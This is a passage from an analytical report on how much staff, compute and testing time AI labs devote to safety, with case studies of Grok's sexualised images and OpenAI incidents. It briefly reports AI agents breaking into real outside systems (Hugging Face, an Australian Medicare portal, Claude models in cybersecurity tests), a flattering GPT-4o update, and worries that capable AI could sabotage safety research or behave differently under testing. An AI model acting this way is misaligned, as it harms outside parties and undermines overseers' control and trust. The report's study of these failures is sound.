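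Gan ran the model to find out when a lab should use its safety compute. In his main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Raising safety's share of compute to a constant 15% or so, by taking compute from customers, lowers it to 58%. Starting with more than a third and cutting back to 5% by the halfway point takes the same amount from customers but lowers the chance to 51%, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. These percentages depend on risk judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's example, so they aren't forecasts. The argument about timing is more useful, and it counts against keeping safety's share constant.

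The AI Futures Project objects to constant shares because most of the time gained by limiting capability research to a fixed percentage comes while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather gain time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. It would prefer to limit the risk itself, as estimated by outside assessors, though it concedes that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates.

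Others would wait for a trigger. IFP, a US think tank, proposes moving compute and talent towards safety, or towards getting existing AI into wider use, only once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. The forum post by ptd proposes 25% of compute for safety when models reach 205 points on Epoch AI's index. The post puts GPT-6 Astra at 169, so if scores rise by 14 points a year, the commitment would take effect about two and a half years after that model. The 25% is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. This is weak support because engineers know which pumps, barriers and backup systems a reactor needs and can add up the cost, but nobody has an equivalent list for a very capable AI model.

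Calculating these shares requires separating safety research from capability research, but much work is both. For example, a better way of spotting a model's mistakes can make it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project would make labs publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute, so that competitors would also get any capability research they slipped in. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err in that direction, because a company under pressure would relabel whatever it could as safety research. Under this definition, Anthropic's 6% might shrink considerably.

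Labs would also have to keep better records of how they use their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues for regular reports on this, checked by outside auditors. The main agreement between labs and the US government is currently a White House accord on monitoring models, with independent audits, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan notes that it sets no minimum amount of compute for safety research.

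A minimum share would be a better rule than a minimum number of staff per FLOP, because a lab could comply with it. But the existing proposals of a quarter or a third are more like starting points for negotiation than estimates of what the work requires.

### Time to test before release

Safety staff and compute are of little use if a lab leaves too little time between finishing a model and releasing it. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023), OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to attack GPT-4 over six months. Two years later, the same newspaper reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, and that people involved described less thorough work and too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that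 some evaluators had less than a week.

Hiring can't easily make up for a cut of that size. If the 50 experts had worked full-time for 26 weeks, doing the same work in one week would take 1,300 people. The true number would be lower because many of them were probably part-time. But some problems also take time to emerge. Windows Central cites a source who said testers didn't find dangerous abilities in GPT-4 until two months into testing. It also reports that in 2024 OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before the safety team had run its tests.

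These reports rely on anonymous sources, and a short period with the final model doesn't always mean little testing. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, so some of the work can happen before the final version exists. Staff can also reuse automated tests from one model to the next. But results from an early version may not hold for the one that customers get, and a test written for the previous model can miss a new ability. Headcount is a poor guide to how well a particular release was tested if the testers had only four days with the finished model.

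### Small teams and automated research

There is also a case against using ratios at all. A few people with the right knowledge can find what a large team would miss. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor and one of the experts who tested GPT-4, got the model to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. Ten more testers without his training might not have known what to ask, or whether the answer was any good. A lab can also apply one team's method for catching dangerous requests to every copy of every model it runs.

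AI now makes small teams more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft of Gan's paper under his direction, so one economist could do work that might otherwise have needed a research assistant or two. OpenAI had a larger ambition in 2023, when it set out to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and run it at enormous scale. Jan Leike, who co-led that effort, now leads a team at Anthropic whose work includes automated alignment research.

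The best outside evidence on automation inside a lab comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the increase (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strongly it supports those conclusions.

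METR's estimate is about progress in capabilities, and Anthropic's 12% covers AI-driven research of every kind, so neither shows how much safety research AI can do. AI probably helps most where a computer can score the result, such as generating thousands of attacks on a model's safeguards and recording which succeed. Judging whether a safety method will still work on a more capable model is harder to automate, partly because that model may behave differently when it is being tested. Staff also have to trust the AI doing the work. The AI Futures Project warns that sufficiently capable systems could sabotage research or train the next model to share their own goals.

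Automation also adds to the workload it is supposed to reduce. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in 2026 that faster training and much shorter release cycles had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the labs' safety teams. 苗 argues that these teams have more to do with each generation of models and less time to do it. If AI doubles the speed of both development and testing, testers test twice as many models but gain no spare time, and they have many more agents to monitor.

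## How many staff do everyday harms require?

Outsiders can estimate the staffing for everyday harms better than for other kinds of safety work, because much of the job is covering shifts and reading cases, and simple arithmetic gives the number of people needed for both. The example here is a lab that offers the public a chatbot and an image generator.

Staffing one post around the clock takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year. A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year after holidays, illness and training, so each post needs about five people (8,760 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 5.2).

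Most safety work can wait until the morning, except for cases where a few hours' delay could lead to a death or leave a child in danger. The minimum size of the team depends heavily on how the lab covers those cases.

### What software can do, and where it needs people

In child safety, software can check uploaded images against databases of hashes (digital fingerprints) of confirmed abuse images and block many requests for such material. But a new image has no hash on file, so a person may have to judge whether it shows abuse and whether a real child is at risk. US companies must report abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as they find it.

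Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked four makers of AI companions (chatbots designed to act as friends or partners) how they handled such cases. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that Character.AI, the largest of the four, confirmed 1,527 user reports of child sexual exploitation or abuse between July and September 2025, about 17 a day. The company told NCMEC when it detected known abuse material in users' prompts, but it did not do the same for new material, which is harder for software to identify.

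Software can also detect signs of suicidal thinking and show the user a helpline without overnight staff. Yet three of the four companion services, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, did not direct users to help when prompts mentioned self-harm. A lab needs staff when it considers contacting someone outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert if they seem to be in serious danger. Software flags the conversation, and "a small team of specially trained people" reviews it before any alert goes out. The team usually aims to finish within an hour, and meeting that target at all hours requires overnight staff.

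An image generator can refuse to undress people in photographs, the abuse for which xAI's Grok became notorious, and software can check finished images for nudity. But software can't determine from a private photograph whether the person in it consented. Victims need someone who can hear their complaint, find the images and remove them. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms that host users' content 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request, so a platform that receives a request on Friday evening must act by Sunday evening.

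For fraud, software can link accounts that share a payment card, a device or a script, and slow them down automatically. An investigator then has to distinguish a scam operation from a call centre that sends thousands of similar messages, and decide whether to ban a possible paying customer. Choosing the penalty also requires judgement. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child abuse material, and eSafety did not consider the suspension appropriate.

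Before a release, software can send a model thousands of test prompts and score most of the answers. People have to devise new attacks and judge the borderline answers. Small companies often use several models made by others, and each one needs testing. Chub AI and Nomi tested only some of theirs, and eSafety acknowledged that a company may lack the skills, budget or staff to test them all.

When something goes wrong after release, monitoring software can raise an alarm and restore an earlier version. A person still has to decide whether to switch off a popular feature, and needs the authority to do so at night without waiting for the chief executive's approval. An on-call engineer can do this from home, so incident response doesn't require someone at a desk around the clock.

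Appeals can wait a day or two, but they need people because moderation systems make many mistakes. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*. The error rate across all decisions is presumably much lower, since people appeal the ones they think are wrong. But 30% is high enough that a lab shouldn't treat appeals as a formality, and should have someone other than the original reviewer hear them.

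### A minimum roster

This table gives a minimum roster for the example lab, working in one language.

| Job | Cover | People |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis conversations | One person on duty at all times | 5 |
| Child safety and sexual image abuse | One person on duty at all times, plus two weekday specialists | 7 |
| Fraud and account enforcement | Weekdays | 3 |
| Testing before release | Weekdays | 4 |
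| Safeguards engineering and incident response | Weekdays, with one person on call | 6 |
| Appeals | Weekdays | 2 |
| Management | Weekdays | 2 |
| **Total** | | **29** |

Only the staffing for the two continuous posts is based on arithmetic. Ten people provide 17,000 of the 17,520 hours those posts need each year, and the weekday specialists would have to cover the remaining 520. The other staff numbers are judgements. For example, six engineers would each be on call one week in six, and with four testers, two could test text and two could test images.

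The total would fall to 24 if one person at a time covered both crisis conversations and child safety, and rise to 39 if two people were always on duty for each, so that nobody had to judge distressing cases alone. Outsourcing the night shifts would shrink the payroll but not the number of hours that need covering.

Character.AI's staffing provides a rough check on these numbers. The company told eSafety that 37 people worked on trust and safety, the industry's usual name for this work: 16 moderators (11 of them contractors), 5 engineers who spent at least half their time on it, and 16 others. Sixteen moderators are enough to keep about three posts staffed around the clock. eSafety called the staff numbers limited, given how many people reportedly used the service.

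Chai had 6.5 people, enough for one continuous post and little else. Chub AI and Nomi had nobody dedicated to the work. Nomi's seven employees shared the work, and they could not have covered both continuous posts even if they had done nothing else.

### From users to reviewers

The roster is the minimum needed for coverage, regardless of how many cases arrive. The best available figures for estimating the number of cases come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

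OpenAI has not said how many of these cases its staff read. Suppose that 1% reach a human reviewer, that each takes ten minutes, and that a reviewer spends an average of 25 hours a week on cases. The rest of the working week goes to breaks, training and time away from distressing material, and the average also allows for holidays. The calculation is then:

1.2 million × 1% = 12,000 cases a week  
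12,000 × 10 minutes = 2,000 hours a week  
2,000 ÷ 25 = 80 reviewers

All three assumptions are guesses, and the number of staff required changes in direct proportion to each. The next table keeps the 25 hours fixed and varies the other two.

| Share of cases reaching a reviewer | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1% | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| 10% | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |

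The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, so the table can't show how many reviewers OpenAI needs. The share of cases sent to a person affects the estimate far more than any plausible difference in reading speed. That share is partly a policy choice. For example, Trusted Contact sends cases to reviewers only for users who have named a contact. If 2% of the people at risk had named one, and half of them triggered a review in a given week, reviewers would see cases from 1% of the people at risk that week.

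If OpenAI's "small team" has 20 people who each review six cases an hour, they can handle 3,000 cases a week, or one for every 400 people showing signs of suicidal planning.

The number of cases could be higher, because some people will trigger more than one review in a week. Software will also flag novelists, nurses and worried parents, and if half the flags are false alarms, reviewers have twice as many cases to read. OpenAI estimated that another 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and reviewing those cases at the same rate could increase the work by almost 50%.

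At low volumes, staffing depends more on the need for continuous cover than on the number of cases. In the table, reviewing 0.1% of cases at ten minutes each requires eight reviewers. But those cases take 200 hours a week, and a week has only 168, so two people would always have to be on duty, which requires about ten staff. A lab with 10 million weekly users and the same rates as OpenAI would have 150 cases a week at the 1% assumption, which is enough work for one full-time reviewer. It would still need five to keep someone on duty day and night.

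Eighty reviewers would equal 40% of the roughly 200 safety staff that Mentat reported at OpenAI. But a count of employees would leave out any reviewers who were contractors, like most of Character.AI's moderators.

### Comparisons with social media and nuclear power

eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) contains an unusually detailed record of what happened when a company cut its safety staff. Twitter, now X, had to give the regulator staff numbers from just before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and from the end of May 2023.

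| | Before the purchase | End of May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators, including contractors | 2,720 | 2,356 | −13% |
| Median response to reports about tweets | 10 hours | 12 hours | +20% |
| Median response to reports about direct messages | 16 hours | 28 hours | +75% |

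X responded more slowly to reports of hateful conduct, as one would expect after such cuts, but it also received more of them per day. It counted about 865,000 in the 277 days before the purchase and about 830,000 in the 216 days after it, a 23% rise in the daily number. The company was also reinstating suspended accounts and changing its policies at the time, so the cuts can't explain the whole delay.

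Losing engineers may have mattered as much as losing moderators. X kept 87% of its moderators but only a fifth of its trust and safety engineers. It had no automated tools for detecting hateful conduct in direct messages, where response times rose most. But response times don't show whether X's decisions were right. The share of reports that X upheld hardly changed, going from 0.86% to 0.75%.

Social media is an imperfect comparison for chatbots in other ways too. A harmful post can spread before moderators review it, but its readers can report it. A chatbot conversation usually has one human participant, who may not want to report anything, so a lab depends more on its own detection. A lab also controls the model that writes the replies, so it can prevent some harm by retraining it.

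The DSA requires very large platforms to publish the number of moderators for each official EU language. These reports could provide a benchmark for labs, but the numbers are hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. A moderator who speaks three languages can be counted three times. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it, and X listed more English speakers than it had moderators. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without assigning them to any language.

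YouTube also reported 479 million monthly users in the EU, or about 80,000 per moderator. ChatGPT would need about 2,000 moderators to match that ratio for its 159 million monthly users in the EU, but this isn't a sensible target. YouTube did not explain what its 6,024 moderators covered, and its user count included 47 million people in the Netherlands, which has a population of 18 million. Publishing videos publicly also creates different moderation work from answering private questions.

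The reports are more useful for showing that staffing depends on language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that languages of the Global South received on average 55% of English's allocation of moderators on YouTube and 7.5% on Twitter. A lab that wanted a native speaker available at all times in each of the EU's 24 official languages would need about 124 people for crisis conversations alone. Machine translation can greatly reduce that number, but a reviewer reading a translation may miss slang or irony that changes how dangerous a message sounds.

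Nuclear power has a legal minimum crew, which AI lacks. The long-standing US rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), requires a site with one running reactor to have at least two licensed senior operators and two licensed operators on each shift. Keeping those four posts filled around the clock takes about 21 people, by the same arithmetic as before.

The number doesn't transfer to AI. A reactor needs the same crew whether it supplies a hundred thousand homes or a million, while a chatbot's caseload grows with its users. Reactor operators also work with a known set of controls and emergency procedures and have passed licensing exams, which have no equivalent for AI safety staff. The rule covers only the operating crew, not the much larger staff who maintain and guard the plant. But it specifies who must be on duty, which is a better model for a lab than a required share of employees. A regulator could require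 a trained person with the power to suspend a feature to be on duty or on call whenever the service is running, and could check this from the shift records.

### What the law requires instead

No law appears to set a minimum number of safety staff for an AI developer in proportion to its size or number of users. Online-safety laws mostly require particular functions and results, and leave staffing to the company. The newer laws on frontier developers focus on documents and reporting.

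Australia comes closest to specifying how many staff are needed. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) covers "high impact" generative AI services, along with many other websites and apps. Section 19 requires a provider to have, "or have access to", enough people with the right skills, experience and qualifications to comply with the standard at all times, so contractors count. To comply, a provider must investigate users' reports, regularly test its models for their ability to produce child abuse and pro-terror material, and alert the authorities as soon as practicable to evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone in Australia.

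The word "sufficient" leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement. eSafety said that some of the companion chatbots had insufficient trust and safety staff. This was easy to conclude because two of them had none, but it would be much harder to show that a company with 37 such staff needed 50.

In Britain, the first difficulty is determining whether the Online Safety Act applies. As of March 2025, covered services included chatbots that several people can use together, chatbots that users make and share, and AI tools that search multiple websites, according to Inside Global Tech's *Ofcom explains how the UK Online Safety Act will apply* (2025). Covered services must assess the risks to their users, take proportionate measures against those risks and make reporting easy. DataGuidance reported that Ofcom, the regulator, recommended measures in its draft codes that included naming a person accountable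 for compliance and having a content moderation function able to take down illegal posts quickly. The draft measures did not specify how many moderators a service needs.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the EU's strictest platform rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*).

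The designation might not require OpenAI to publish how many moderators it has. The first paragraph of Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, requires regular reports from both very large platforms and very large search engines. The second paragraph, which requires the number of moderators for each language and their qualifications, names only platforms. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) says the staffing requirement also covers search engines, but the wording of Article 42 supports the narrower reading. On that reading, OpenAI would have to publish its risk assessment, its measures against those risks and an outside audit, but could keep the number of people doing the work private.

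Article 41 of the DSA sets a legal minimum of one compliance officer for very large platforms and search engines. The officer must work in a compliance function that is independent of the company's operations and has sufficient authority and resources. Article 20 also requires platforms, but not search engines, to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, and bars them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. Even so, one person could nominally supervise a very large number of decisions.

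### Could better classifiers replace the staff?

A lab might object that these estimates are already out of date, and that it should spend its money on better classifiers instead of counting staff. A classifier is software that sorts messages or images into categories such as "self-harm" or "fraud". It can read every conversation in seconds, and a modern AI model may judge a difficult case better than a tired contractor who has ten minutes for it.

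At high volumes, no plausible number of staff could find harmful outputs by reading them all. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.4 Thinking produces 466 harassment violations per million outputs before other protections. At that rate, a service producing a billion outputs a day would produce 466,000 violations daily. Improving the model can also prevent harm directly. OpenAI said its 2025 changes cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. More than 170 mental health experts helped with that work, but they didn't have to be on duty whenever someone used the improved model.

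Small improvements in a classifier can also save a lot of review work. Suppose a classifier checks 800 million users a week, correctly flags 90% of the 1.2 million who are at risk, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That produces 1.08 million correct flags and about 8 million false ones, so about one flag in eight is correct. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% instead, more than half of the flags are correct and the total drops from 9.1 million to 1.9 million, which would help a lab more than quadrupling its review staff.

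But the classifier still misses 120,000 people a week, and hiring more people to read its flags won't help them. Someone has to look for missed cases among the users it did not flag. About one in 6,650 of those users would be a missed case, so finding 100 by random sampling would mean checking about 665,000. At one minute each, that would take six people more than a year. In practice, a lab would concentrate on the cases that are hardest to classify and use another model to sort them first. That saves most of the labour, although two models trained on similar data may miss the same cases.

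The reports from social media show why this checking matters. Facebook stated that 96% of the content its automated moderation flagged did break the rules (its precision), but that the system caught only 52% of rule-breaking content (its recall). It also reported an accuracy of 100%, which is possible after rounding because almost all content is harmless and the system correctly leaves it alone. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for content posted by users, which probably reflects an odd method of calculation more than a nearly useless system. Trujillo and colleagues found such inconsistencies throughout the reports, so these numbers are poor evidence of how well the tools work. A lab that relies on classifiers needs staff who can measure more reliably how well those classifiers work.

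Among AI companion companies, those without safety staff also knew the least about how accurate their tools were. Chub AI told eSafety that it had no error rates for any of its tools. Nomi used to have them for some tools but no longer recorded them. Character.AI, with 37 people, measured precision and recall, although it did not calculate a single error rate either. Three companies are too few to establish a general rule, but measurement is plausibly one of the first tasks companies drop when nobody has time for it.

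Better classifiers would therefore reduce the need for the 80 reviewers in the earlier example much more than for the 29 people in the minimum roster. A lab could reasonably let software close routine fraud cases and draft replies to appeals, which might save several posts. The lab would still need someone on duty at night to decide whether to alert a stranger's family, and engineers to notice when the classifier stops working.

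## Do labs with small safety teams do more harm?

A staffing estimate shows how many people the work needs, but not what happens at a lab that has far fewer. xAI was one such lab. It had almost no AI safety staff in 2025, and its chatbot, Grok, then produced millions of sexualised images. But labs with many more safety staff have also had serious failures, and a shortage of people doesn't explain all of those failures.

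### xAI before the scandal

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. Sexual images were mainly other people's responsibility. A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety and the model's behaviour. X, the social network that merged with xAI in March 2025, had its own safety teams and had told eSafety that it had more than 2,300 moderators in 2023. The figure of two or three therefore leaves out most of the people who might have prevented what happened next.

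Musk returned to xAI from his government post in May 2025 and pressed staff to make Grok more popular. He promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. The company released flirtatious AI companions and asked the staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual and disturbing material. xAI had originally told several teams to skip such material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, but two people said this rule had changed by the summer. One worker on the image generator often saw users ask Grok to undress someone, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time.

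X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. X's filters could recognise only known abuse images. In early December, three of the senior leaders responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. That month xAI built its image editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them.

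This account comes mostly from former employees, some of whom are anonymous and may have had grievances. But Siddiqui and colleagues also obtained a copy of the waiver and the instructions for the AI companions, and neither Musk nor the two companies answered their questions. New Mexico now makes a similar claim, that staff warnings were ignored, in a lawsuit against Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

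### How many images Grok made

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the nine days to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. These figures come from a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

The best-known estimate of how many were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok publicly posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. The group used AI to help classify the sample, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). People also reviewed it, a CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner for *Concerns rise over online harm after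 data reveals scale of sexualised images*. An image counted as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

By that definition, 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and 101 of them appeared to show children. CCDH scaled these counts up to the full set of images:

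12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images  
101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,200 sexualised images of children

A random sample of 20,000 gives the first estimate a sampling error of only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 images. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition matters much more than the sampling. CCDH counted adults in swimwear, and an image alone doesn't show whether the person in it is real or agreed to it, so three million is not a count of non-consensual images. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the full set, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*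 (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 images contained people in minimal clothing. An AI model classified someone as looking 18 or younger in 2% of the images. That is four times CCDH's share for children, but AI Forensics included 18-year-olds and apparently did not require the image to be sexual.

Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. CCDH is an opponent of X, but the other two analyses support its general finding. Even if only a tenth of its three million images were non-consensual pictures of real people, that would be 300,000 in 11 days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak. All three analyses covered only what Grok posted publicly on X, not what users made privately in its app or on its website.

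### The company's response

X at first blamed its users, warning on 4 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", and that if adversarial prompts made it do something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately".

On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, and about a week later it stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. After that, the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website. xAI said it would block such images in the app wherever they were illegal, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that US users could still make them in the app.

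Removing the existing images also took time. According to South West Londoner, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. The same share of the full estimate would be about 6,700 images.

After the scandal, xAI tried to recruit more people to its AI safety team. It also advertised for engineers to build software that detects abuse, spam and child safety violations, and for a manager to handle law enforcement requests. But it was also losing senior people. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February. By then, six of the 12 founders had left. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the exact reasons were unclear.

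Two former employees attributed some of the departures to safety concerns. They told The Verge that many staff had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes a description of safety as a "dead org at xAI". Musk said he had let some people go in a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution", and replied to the criticism that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). The claim of "zero safety" is an exaggeration, since xAI had a few safety staff and published test results for its models, but it suggests that those staff had little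 influence.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was failing to prioritise safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). He worked on post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves, and is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, according to The American Bazaar. His reported warnings concerned discrimination and information about weapons of mass destruction, not the undressing of people in photographs. If a court accepts his account, it will be evidence that xAI fired someone for working on safety, which is worse than failing to hire such a person.

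### Whether the abuse stopped

The abuse continued after the public flood of deepfakes ended in January. In June 2026, Wired found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, including some of Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some of the content became unavailable after Wired asked about it. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly.

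Wired's dozens of images can't be compared with the figure of three million, because Wired looked for examples and did not estimate a total. Its investigation shows that the abuse continued, but not how common it was. In preliminary findings that month, Canada's privacy commissioner said xAI might have broken federal privacy law by launching without proper safeguards. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new safeguards worked.

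Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through the app and website after X's January announcement, and that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded ways round the limits (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that sexual content involving minors "is abhorrent", that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and that it reports offenders to the police. It has also sued at least three users. Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) describes a longer statement in which the company said it had "acted promptly" to tighten the image generator's protections.

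Harrison Dupré also writes that NCMEC, which receives xAI's reports of child abuse material, has said the company almost always leaves out key information. She writes that this makes more than 90% of the reports useless.

### Failures at better-staffed labs

OpenAI had around 200 safety staff by Mentat's count, and its record is also poor. In 2025 it released a GPT-4o update that was excessively flattering and agreeable, which is especially dangerous for users who are delusional or in crisis. It then withdrew the update worldwide, and in the Future of Life Institute's company survey it cited the withdrawal as a case of successfully restoring an earlier model. The withdrawal was a good response, but OpenAI should have caught the fault before release.

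A much more serious case involved a 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured nearly 30. Months earlier, 12 OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT as a sign of imminent risk to others and recommended telling the police. The company reportedly rejected the recommendation and only banned the account. The attacker then opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect. OpenAI first said the case had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the company made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible.

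OpenAI had enough people to notice the danger in this case. Its staff read the conversations, understood them and recommended the right action, but lacked the authority to take it. Doubling their number would probably not have changed the decision, though it might have helped find the second account.

Two other failures involved OpenAI's AI agents. One was the intrusion into Hugging Face, which Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, linked to researchers' fears that safety measures were lagging behind the race to build more powerful systems. The other was a breach of an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely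 unacceptable".

Anthropic had similar trouble. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not find that the models had tried to conceal anything in those four cases.

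These incidents show that serious failures can happen even at labs with large safety teams. Such teams may still be useful, because nobody knows how many other failures the safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic prevented.

### Harm grades and staff numbers

Comparing all the major labs is more informative than listing their worst moments. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades nine labs on "Current Harms". The next table lists those grades with the available staff numbers, mostly McAleese's estimates of technical safety researchers in September 2025.

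| Lab | Current Harms grade | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | 40 (McAleese) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 30 (McAleese) |
| OpenAI | C | 15 (McAleese) or about 200 (Mentat) |
| Z.ai | C− | "10+", on product safety (company's figure) |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | No figure |
| Meta | D− | 5, in one new group (McAleese) |
| DeepSeek | D− | No figure |
| xAI | F | 2 or 3 for most of 2025 (Siddiqui and colleagues) |
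| Mistral | F | No figure |

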